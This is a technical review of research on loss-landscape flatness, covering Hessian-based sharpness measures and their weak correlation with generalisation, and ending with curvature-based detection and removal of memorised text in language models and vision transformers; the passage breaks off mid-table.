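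The link between relative flatness and generalisation requires representative training data and labels that stay constant near each training point. The correlation disappeared in an artificial dataset that didn't meet the label condition. The theoretical bound is also weak in high dimensions, since with $m$ examples and $d$ features it shrinks only as $m^{-2/(4+d)}$. With 512 features, this factor is 0.96 for 50,000 examples and 0.93 for 50 million. Across 110 small CIFAR-10 networks, however, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace or the other measures tested.

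#### An exact formula for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapt relative flatness to networks whose last convolutional layer feeds an average over the image and then a softmax. For one image, the trace of that layer's Hessian is exactly

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\lVert\bar\phi\rVert^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j),$$

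where $\bar\phi$ is the average input patch and $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The formula needs no random vectors. On small test layers it took milliseconds, compared with about three seconds for a Hutchinson estimate from 500 vectors.

Their flatness measure multiplies each class's term by the squared length of its filter $k_j$, but leaves out the terms of $\kappa$ that pair different classes. Unlike $\kappa$, it can therefore change when the same vector is added to every filter, even though this shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and filters 1 and −1, the full sum is 0.42 and the shortened one is 0.21. Adding 10 to both filters keeps the full sum at 0.42 but raises the shortened one to 21. Plain gradient descent never changes the average filter, so the omission may matter little when comparing networks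 with the same initialisation.

In 84 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the generalisation gap. The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.12 for VGG-16, so the paper's claim that it is consistent across architectures is hard to support.

Another limit appears in comparisons between data augmentation methods. Lower values went with smaller gaps among networks trained with the same augmentation, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. But the order reversed between methods, and networks trained without augmentation had the lowest average value (2.5, against 4.3 to 5.0 for the others) and the largest gap. Prediction confidence is a plausible cause, since the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ still shrinks as predictions become more certain.

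### Soft rank and the Takeuchi criterion

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, count steep directions instead of adding up their steepness. With weight-decay strength $\mu$, their soft rank is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(H(H+\mu I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\mu$ adds about 1 to the soft rank, and one far below it adds about 0. For $\mu=0.001$ and eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.001 and 0, the soft rank is 2.5. Raising the top eigenvalue from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the soft rank.

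The measure comes from the Takeuchi information criterion, a classical result for models fitted by maximum likelihood. With many examples $m$, the expected generalisation gap is about

$$\frac1m\,\mathrm{tr}(CH^{-1}),$$

where $C$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over examples and $g$ is the gradient for one example. If $C=H$, each direction adds $1/m$ to the gap, whatever its curvature. Weight decay replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\mu I)^{-1}$, so a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds only $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ divided by $m$. Adding these contributions gives the soft rank divided by $m$.

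$C=H$ requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Its errors and confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. For models that are not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of squared error to predicted uncertainty, but this ratio cannot be estimated from training data once a network overfits. In the one-weight classifier at $w=10$, the ratio is 0.000045 on the training data and about 2,200 on new data.

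The measures were tested on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), and the tests used the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Soft rank, K-FAC approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The soft rank has a large advantage over the trace, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the experiments varied weight decay and only the soft rank's formula includes $\mu$. The soft rank's correlation also weakened as overfitting increased.

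Rescaling can still change the soft rank. The change is negligible in the two-weight network with $\mu=0.001$, where the soft rank is 0.9995 at $(1,1)$ and 0.99999 at $(10,\,0.1)$. It can be large when there are many small eigenvalues. With the same $\mu$, a million eigenvalues of 0.00001 contribute 9,900 to the soft rank, and multiplying them all by 100 raises this to 500,000. Shoham and colleagues answer that weight decay rules out arbitrary rescaling, because a rescaled network has a different penalty and so is no longer a minimum.

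### Does training reach the rescaled networks?

Granziol points out that the parametrisation stays fixed in practice, since people don't train a network and then multiply one of its layers by 10. Granziol also notes that rescaling distorts gradients as much as Hessians, yet gradient descent works well. The comparison with gradients is only partly convincing, because an optimiser can work well in one parametrisation even if its steps would differ in another, whereas generalisation depends only on the function.

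The better defence is that training barely moves along these directions. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along any continuous symmetry of the loss. In the two-weight network, the gradient is proportional to $(w_2,w_1)$ and the rescaling direction is $(w_1,-w_2)$, so their dot product is zero. With very small steps, the difference $D=w_1^2-w_2^2$ therefore keeps its initial value, and training ends at a minimum with

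$$\lambda_{\max}=\sqrt{D^2+4}.$$

A start at $(1.2,\,0.3)$ leads to $\lambda_{\max}=2.4$. Reaching 100.01 would take an initial difference of almost 100 between the squared weights. Weight decay pulls the two weights towards equal size, which also lowers $\lambda_{\max}$. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) reports that larger models also have arbitrarily sharp solutions when one weight matrix is small enough, but that training tends towards flat ones.

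This defence rules out extreme rescalings but not moderate ones. Training from $(3,\,0.3)$ leads to the same function with $\lambda_{\max}=9.1$, almost four times the value from the first start. Adam can also move along the rescaling direction, because it divides each weight's gradient by a different number. Granziol's thirtyfold differences arose in ordinary training.

Raw values of $\lambda_{\max}$ or the trace are therefore comparable only between networks with similar weight sizes and confidence after training. Andriushchenko and colleagues take a similar precaution by comparing only networks with the same architecture, measured on the same training points.

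| Difference between the networks | Is a raw comparison reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | Yes, if the final training losses are similar |
| Stage of training | Only if weight sizes and confidence have changed little |
| Learning rate | For studying stability, but not as evidence about generalisation |
| Weight decay or optimiser | No, because both change the scale of the weights |
| Architecture or normalisation layers | No, because the weights play different roles |

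Adaptive sharpness, which accounts for weight size, is a useful check on raw sharpness. If the two measures rank a pair of networks in opposite order, the difference in raw sharpness probably reflects the scale of the weights.

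## Does sharpness predict test error in modern networks?

No standard measure of sharpness reliably predicts test error in modern networks. In large vision and language models, sharper networks sometimes generalize better, and the correlation between sharpness and test error can be positive or negative depending on the measure, the networks compared and the test data. The correlation is more consistent among networks that differ in only a few respects. The strongest evidence for it comes from language models that reach the same training loss but differ in how well they adapt to new tasks.

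### Three different claims

The claim that flat minima generalise better can mean three different things, each of which can be true while the others are false. It can mean that flatter networks have lower test error across many different training settings, or only among similar runs, such as those that differ in random seed or learning rate. It can also mean that flattening a network, with everything else unchanged, would lower its test error.

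Suppose two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 10% and 12%. Two more, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 5 and 6 and test errors of 3% and 4%. Within each pair, the flatter network has lower test error, but both augmented networks are sharper and have lower test error than either unaugmented one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Even a perfect correlation within each pair would not establish causation, because changing the learning rate can affect both curvature and test error.

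### Large vision and language models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which scales the change in each weight to that weight's size, on much larger models than earlier studies had. Their strong hypothesis was that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which would suggest a possible causal link. Their weak hypothesis was that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

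They measured the link with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation like those in the earlier studies. It is the share of pairs in which the sharper network has higher test error, minus the share in which it has lower error. In the example with four networks, two of the six pairs are in the expected order and four are not, so $\tau=-0.33$.

To give sharpness a fair chance, each comparison used a single architecture and training set. The main groups were:

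- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. All but the original were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

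The table shows $\tau$ at the smallest perturbation radius tested, where sharpness most closely reflects the Hessian. "Normalised" means that sharpness was measured with the scale of the logits removed. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and HANS contains sentence pairs designed to defeat simple word-matching rules.

| Networks and test data | Worst case | Worst case, normalised | Average case | Average case, normalised |
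|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers from scratch, ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.09 | −0.55 | 0.46 |
| Vision transformers pre-trained on a larger ImageNet, ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.49 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| BERT, HANS (word overlap) | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

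Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis holds in any of these settings. The best result for sharpness, the correlation of 0.46, means that the average-case measure with normalised logits put 73% of the pairs in the expected order. The same measure's correlation was 0.31 to 0.44 on five other image test sets, but slightly negative for the pre-trained transformers and close to zero for CLIP on ImageNet. Someone with a new group of networks would not know in advance which result to expect.

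For transformers trained from scratch, normalising the logits changed the correlation from −0.55 to 0.46. Differences in confidence therefore probably account for much of that negative correlation, but they don't explain the correlations that stayed negative after normalisation.

The BERT models differed only in their random seed, so they are a clean test among similar runs. They performed almost equally well on MNLI, which left little to predict. On one part of HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, but sharpness did not predict which models did better.

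#### A test closer to the minimum

The ImageNet transformers had not fully fitted their training data, so their worst-case sharpness may have reflected slope more than curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, augmentation, SAM strength, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

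Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, worst-case adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation $\tau$ was only 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. For the transformers, it was −0.20 with normalised logits and −0.68 without, and there was no strong positive correlation even among models with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

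The correlation also depended on the radius. For the ResNets, the average-case measure with normalised logits had a correlation of 0.18 at a radius of 0.1 and −0.46 at 0.8. A researcher who tries several radii and reports only the best result could find support for either conclusion.

### Why the direction changes

Sharpness largely reflects the learning rate. In both CIFAR-10 groups, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially when augmentation and mixup were the same. A high learning rate often helps networks trained from scratch, so the flatter ones tend to do better. In fine-tuning, however, a high learning rate can damage useful features learned earlier. The CLIP models fine-tuned at higher rates were flatter but made more errors on unfamiliar kinds of images.

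This also weakens some of the earlier positive evidence. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all four may therefore be measuring one underlying effect several times.

The right measure also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a network that consists of copies of the two-weight network, one for each input, and outputs $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$ with $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling of the weight changes, average-case sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i|\beta_i|$.

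| Function $\beta$ | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ | 2 | 0.5 |

Average-case sharpness is lower for the function that uses one input, and worst-case sharpness is lower for the one that uses all four. The average-case measure is therefore the better predictor of test error when the true rule depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure would be better when it depends on many. In 200 such networks trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Nobody knows which kind of flatness, if any, predicts low test error on natural images or text.

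### Prediction among similar runs

Mason-Williams and colleagues found a case of Simpson's paradox in 240 ResNet-18 and 240 VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with matched random seeds, two batch sizes and two learning rates. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones had clearly smaller generalisation gaps. Among those trained with both augmentation and SAM, flatness made no clear difference. The regularised networks were often sharper than the unregularised ones, yet they generalised better, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were more robust to corrupted images.

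They suggest that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function a network has to learn. In an artificial two-class problem, they moved the classes closer together so that the network needed a tighter boundary. Sharpness increased even though the networks still classified new points perfectly. This result is a reason not to compare sharpness between tasks, but it does not explain why regularised networks are sharper on the same task.

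Checkpoints from a single training run are even more alike, but comparing them can be misleading because they have trained for different lengths of time. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) reports that extra training can greatly reduce the Hessian's eigenvalues while test accuracy barely changes. In one run, the checkpoint with the smallest eigenvalue was from epoch 1,000 and had 55.4% accuracy, although epoch 300 had reached 56.9%. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023), the networks that generalised badly had the smallest trace and had trained for the most epochs. Both results would be explained by networks growing more confident in their predictions as they train.

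Extreme sharpness may still be informative, even if ordinary differences mean little. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on $\lambda_{\max}$ and associates unusually large bounds with poor test scores and distorted decision boundaries. An unusually sharp run may therefore deserve a closer look.

### Changing the largest eigenvalue on purpose

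Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed training in ways that lower $\lambda_{\max}$ and checked whether test accuracy improved. Most experiments used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, but the dropout test used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy.

| Change | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Test accuracy |
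|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Higher learning rate and proportionally larger small batches | falls | stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | falls | does not improve, and can fall |
| Very high dropout | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation added | changes little | falls at low learning rates, rises at high ones |

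With batches of 5,000, $\lambda_{\max}$ stayed close to the stability limit $2/\eta$, so raising the learning rate lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ without improving the network. The third row compares settings such as batches of 100 at a learning rate of 0.005 with batches of 500 at 0.025. Test accuracy was similar, but $\lambda_{\max}$ was lower at the higher learning rate.

Kaur and colleagues also found no value of $\lambda_{\max}$ below which flatness started to help. Some networks trained with small and large batches had similarly low values of $\lambda_{\max}$, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate.

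These experiments show that lowering $\lambda_{\max}$ is not enough to improve generalisation. Lowering it may still have an effect that the experiments could not isolate, because each intervention also changes other things. Very high dropout, for instance, could harm the network enough to outweigh a small benefit from flatness. The networks also had similar training accuracy but not necessarily the same loss, so their predictions may have differed in confidence.

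The results are specific to $\lambda_{\max}$, and Kaur and colleagues note that the trace could behave differently. The results also depend partly on the architecture. With batch normalisation, stronger SAM improved accuracy even with large batches.

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had reported a similar result five years earlier. It measured $\lambda_{\max}$ in DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as the early work on batch size had claimed. But the regularisation method that generalised best produced the largest eigenvalues of all.

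### More data can lead to sharper minima

The most dependable way to improve a network is to train it on more data, and this can lead to solutions that look sharp. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them on the same small training set. They estimated the volume of the region around each solution where the training loss stays below 0.1 by moving the weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the loss reached 0.1.

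A fully connected network trained on 60 handwritten digits from MNIST reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 digits, but the better network lay in a much smaller region of low loss on those digits. Fan and colleagues argue that training on 60 digits rarely finds the better solution because its region is so small. With more data, the large regions around poor solutions shrink or disappear, and the better solution's region becomes one of the largest that remain.

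In several image datasets, the greatest distance $r$ that the weights could move followed a power law, $r\propto D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. For the MNIST network, $\alpha$ was −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced the distance to about 28% of its original value.

This doesn't make sharpness desirable, because adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions even more than adding the same number of correct ones, and those networks generalised poorly. With the same training set, SAM and smaller batches both led to larger regions and better test accuracy. Flatness was therefore useful for choosing an optimiser but not for judging the benefit of more data.

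In a space with many dimensions, the longest of the 500 moves dominates the volume estimate, and rescaling the weights can also affect it. The main MNIST comparison is more reliable because most simple summaries of the distances, including the mean and the minimum, gave the same order.

### A flat network can fit noise

The rescaling argument by Dinh and colleagues showed that a sharp network can generalise well. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove the converse point, that a very flat network can generalise badly. They take $n$ evenly spaced inputs on a line and give each one a label of $1$ or $-1$, which may be random. For any $\gamma>0$, some two-layer ReLU network outputs exactly $\gamma$ times the correct label at every training point and satisfies

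$$\lambda_{\max}\le C\,(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

for a constant $C$. With 100 points, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 20 lowers this bound by a factor of about 11,000. The network can therefore memorise random labels at a minimum as flat as anyone likes, provided it is confident enough. Squared error does not allow this, because in this setting every network that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

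Qiao and Wang also prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss under two further conditions, that the outputs are bounded and that the total size of the weights does not grow with $n$. The bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/5}$ regardless of the curvature, so ten times as much data reduces it by about 60%.

Flatness itself helps generalisation where predictions are uncertain. Only uncertain predictions contribute much to the Hessian, so a low $\lambda_{\max}$ forces the learned function to be smooth between the outermost training points with uncertain predictions. This constraint does not apply to the network that memorises random labels, because its predictions are confident everywhere.

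To exclude such networks, Qiao and Wang assume that the learned function approaches the true one as $n$ grows, however slowly, and that it fits the data at least as well as the true one does. Under these conditions, flatness guarantees that the learned function approaches the true one at nearly the fastest possible rate in the region where the true labels are uncertain. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not reach the flat solutions that memorise noise, especially with more data.

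The theorems cover networks with one input and one hidden layer, and they do not show that gradient descent reaches the solutions they describe. Even without that guarantee, the counterexample refutes the claim that flatness alone ensures generalisation under logistic loss.

### When SGD prefers the sharper solution

SGD does not always prefer flat minima, which weakens the argument that its success is indirect evidence in their favour. In the deep linear networks of Xu and colleagues, discussed earlier, SGD reduces the variation between batch gradients, which leads to the flattest solutions only when the label noise is evenly spread across the outputs.

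The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the network have two inputs and two outputs, let the correct function be the identity, and let the noise in one output have $\sigma$ times the standard deviation of the noise in the other. As the number of layers grows, the ratio of the trace that SGD selects to the smallest possible trace approaches

$$\frac{(1+\sigma)(1+1/\sigma)}{4}.$$

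The ratio is 1 for equal noise and about 25 for $\sigma=100$. All these solutions compute the same function, so they have the same test error. Here sharpness reflects only how the noise is distributed.

When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training a linear network, the sharpening stopped, confirming the role of batch noise. They suggest that differences in how predictable words are could explain sharpening in transformers, since "the" is often easy to predict and many nouns are not. An identity for language models casts doubt on this explanation, at least for models close to the best possible loss.

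### Language models with the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, prove that SGD favours a small trace in language models that have learned the true probabilities of the text. In these models, the covariance of the gradient for a single example equals the Hessian, so reducing the gradient's variation between batches is the same as reducing the trace, even if some words are much harder to predict than others. This equality does not hold for the squared-error networks of Xu and colleagues when the noise is uneven, because squared error treats every output as equally noisy.

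Liu and colleagues also provide the best positive evidence for the trace. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest achievable loss and train models to nearly that loss. They then tested how well each model's internal features worked for a new task, mostly by training a linear classifier (a linear probe) on them.

| Comparison at nearly equal pre-training loss | Trace | Accuracy on the new task |
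|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.01 | 55.7% |
| Training that deliberately harms transfer | 19.34 | 50.2% |
| Larger model | 12.6 | 50.5% |
| Smaller model | 19.8 | 40.4% |

The top two rows are for the same transformer architecture with 235 million weights. In separate runs, the trace of the Hessian kept falling after the pre-training loss had levelled off, while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on one kind of artificial text and 4.0 on another.

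The models predict nearly the same probabilities, so differences in confidence, the main problem with many other comparisons, cannot explain the twofold difference in the trace. However, the result concerns transfer to new tasks rather than the generalisation gap, which was almost zero because the models were trained on unlimited artificial text.

The harmful training changed the features directly, and the larger trace may have been a side effect, so the experiments do not show that a smaller trace causes better transfer. Liu and colleagues come closer to a causal argument, though only for a one-layer transformer trained on one artificial language of bracket sequences. They prove that the flattest solution counts the brackets, which the new task requires, while sharper solutions can reach the same loss using random features.

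#### A test on molecules

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested the Hessian trace on models that read molecules as strings of symbols. They saved 17 checkpoints of a model with 4.87 million weights during four passes over 42.4 billion tokens, and evaluated them on 36 tasks, such as predicting solubility or quantum-chemical properties.

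The trace fell almost steadily along with the pre-training loss, but performance on the tasks typically peaked before the end of the first pass, and linear-probe performance then tended to decline. The correlation between the trace and fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive, depending on the task.

Liu and colleagues compared models with almost the same loss, while Sagawa and Kojima compared checkpoints whose loss was still falling. When the trace falls along with the loss, it adds little information beyond the loss. Each checkpoint also has only one trace value, so the trace ranks the checkpoints in the same order for all 36 tasks, even when different checkpoints do best on different tasks.

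The chemical results therefore count against using the trace to decide when to stop pre-training, but they do not refute the finding for models with equal loss. A closer replication would train several chemical models to the same loss with different seeds or optimisers, and check whether the one with the smallest trace transfers best. Sagawa and Kojima recommend choosing a checkpoint by evaluating the candidates on a small validation set from the downstream task.

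## Can curvature show what a network has memorised?

Curvature can suggest what a network has memorised, but it cannot identify memorised content by itself. High curvature at a single training example suggests that the network has memorised that example. When curvature is averaged over a large dataset, however, the weight directions that a language model uses to recite memorised text are mostly flat. Arithmetic and recall of rare facts depend on the same flat directions, so flatness alone does not show that a direction is used for recitation.

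### Curvature around a single example

A standard memorisation score, introduced by Vitaly Feldman, compares how often networks label an example correctly when trained with and without it. If 95% of the networks trained on a photo label it correctly, but only 15% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.8. Computing these scores for a whole dataset requires training thousands of networks.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) proposed a substitute that needs only one training run. The method keeps the weights fixed and measures how the loss on an image curves as its pixels change. Its Hessian therefore contains second derivatives with respect to the input, whereas the Hessian in the rest of this report is taken with respect to the weights.

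Input curvature depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function does not affect it. In the two-weight network, the loss on an example is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2x-y)^2$, whose second derivative with respect to $x$ is $(w_1w_2)^2$. This equals 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, although the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

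The score is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, estimated with ten random-sign vectors and averaged over all training epochs. In ResNet-18 classifiers, mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual images had the highest scores. Without weight decay, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring ImageNet images belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. When Garg and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10, a random mislabelled image scored higher than a random correctly labelled one 97% of the time. With 10% wrong labels, this fell to 93%, about the same as an established method for finding label errors.

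The scores also had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with published memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 on ImageNet. Correlations of that size would be stronger evidence, because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. For independent, exponentially distributed scores, it is about 0.5.

Curvature at the training images rose early in training and then fell as the network overfitted. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's growing confidence, which also flattens the loss with respect to the weights. Averaging over epochs therefore matters, because a single measurement at the end of training could miss examples that the network has memorised thoroughly.

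#### From a correlation to a theorem

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) proves that an example's memorisation score is at most its average input curvature divided by the maximum loss $L$, plus a constant. The curvature in the theorem comes from networks trained without the example.

The constant makes the bound uninformative for realistic datasets. It includes the term $(4m-1)\gamma/L$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ bounds the generalisation gap. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma$ equal to 1% of $L$, this term is about 2,000, but a memorisation score cannot exceed 1.

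The accompanying experiment sorted images into 50 groups by memorisation score and plotted each group's average score against its highest curvature. The relationship was roughly linear on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with deviations at the extremes. Using one maximum per group hides variation within groups, so the plot doesn't show how well curvature predicts an individual image's score.

That distinction matters in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that average input curvature on the training images rose as models began to copy them. On a dataset of faces, curvature on the training and validation images diverged just as copying accelerated. Validation loss did not reveal memorisation on ImageNet, where it kept falling while the models memorised.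 But the curvature at an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

### K-FAC, step by step

Input curvature can help identify memorised examples, but finding which weights store them requires curvature with respect to the weights. K-FAC makes this practical to compute for one layer at a time.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $ga^{\top}$. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix averages products of these gradients, and K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

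$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\otimes aa^{\top}\big]\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]=G\otimes A .$$

The Kronecker product $G\otimes A$ is the large matrix formed by replacing each entry of $G$ with that entry times $A$. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a sample of data through the network and average $aa^{\top}$ to get the input covariance $A$.
2. Draw labels from the network's own predictions, compute the gradients, and average $gg^{\top}$ to get the output-gradient covariance $G$.
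3. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$.
4. Pair them. Each matrix $u_iv_j^{\top}$ is a rank-one component of the weights, with approximate curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights. Its full Fisher block would have $1.9\times10^{15}$ entries, but $A$ and $G$ together have only 137 million.

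K-FAC saves this memory by discarding information about which inputs occur with which gradients. Suppose the input $a$ and gradient $g$ both equal $(1,0)$ for half the examples and $(0,1)$ for the rest. Only the two diagonal weights of $W$ affect the loss, each with curvature $\tfrac12$. But $A$ and $G$ both equal $\tfrac12I$, so K-FAC assigns a curvature of $\tfrac14$ to all four weights. It also ignores curvature between layers, which can be substantial in language models.

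### How sharp examples produce flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for memorised content in transformers. They argue that each memorised example is sharp, but in a different direction from the others.

Suppose one direction has curvature 1 for all of 1,000 examples, while a memorised example has curvature 100 along a direction that no other example uses. The average curvature over the dataset is still 1 along the shared direction, but only 0.1 along the memorised example's direction. The most curved direction for one example is therefore one of the flatter directions for the dataset. Merullo and colleagues write that such directions largely cancel, but "dilute" would be more accurate, because no example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is negative.

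The evidence that memorised examples are sharp with respect to the weights is mostly indirect. Merullo and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues and Ravikumar and colleagues, who measured curvature with respect to the inputs rather than the weights, and say that the distinction is unimportant here. It may matter, because confident predictions contribute little to the Fisher matrix. Text that a model recites confidently could therefore fall in the flat part of the spectrum even without dilution.

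*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) also supports the idea of separate directions, citing a finding that memorised examples produce orthogonal activation patterns and hence orthogonal Hessian directions. The paper notes, however, that word-for-word recitation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

### Removing the flat components

If recitation depends on flat components, deleting them should suppress it. Merullo and colleagues write $W$ as a sum of its K-FAC components, keep those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

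They applied this edit to OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. For the main test, they collected 1,000 passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and used half to choose the settings and half for evaluation. A second test used 512 historical quotations that they had not used to choose the settings.

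They compared the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet is given examples of text to forget and learns from them which weights to switch off. Truncating the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a weight matrix removes the components with the smallest singular values, without using curvature. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Edit | Exact recitation, training passages | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on other text |
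|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet, which suggests that memorised passages share a region of the spectrum. On the 7B model, however, K-FAC's advantage over SVD was only about seven of the 512 quotations, too few to show that curvature information is necessary. Its advantage was clearer on the 1B model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that singular vectors may line up with the curvature directions, but they did not test this directly.

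None of the edits fully erased the memorised text. After the K-FAC edit, positional changes to the prompts raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training could bring it back.

#### What else the edit removed

The edited 7B model kept most of its reasoning ability but lost much of its arithmetic.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
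|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

These ranges cover selected benchmarks, and results on some reasoning tasks were worse. For example, accuracy on a test of following navigation instructions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

In mathematics, the edited model often made mistakes in calculation rather than reasoning. On one problem about sheep, it reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its GSM8K score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. With BalancedSubnet, which had less effect on unfamiliar quotations, the score fell only to 61.0%.

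#### Vision transformers

The best evidence for using curvature to detect memorisation comes from an image classifier, because Merullo and colleagues controlled what it had to memorise. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random, then edited its first and last blocks.

| Measure | No edit | K-FAC | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
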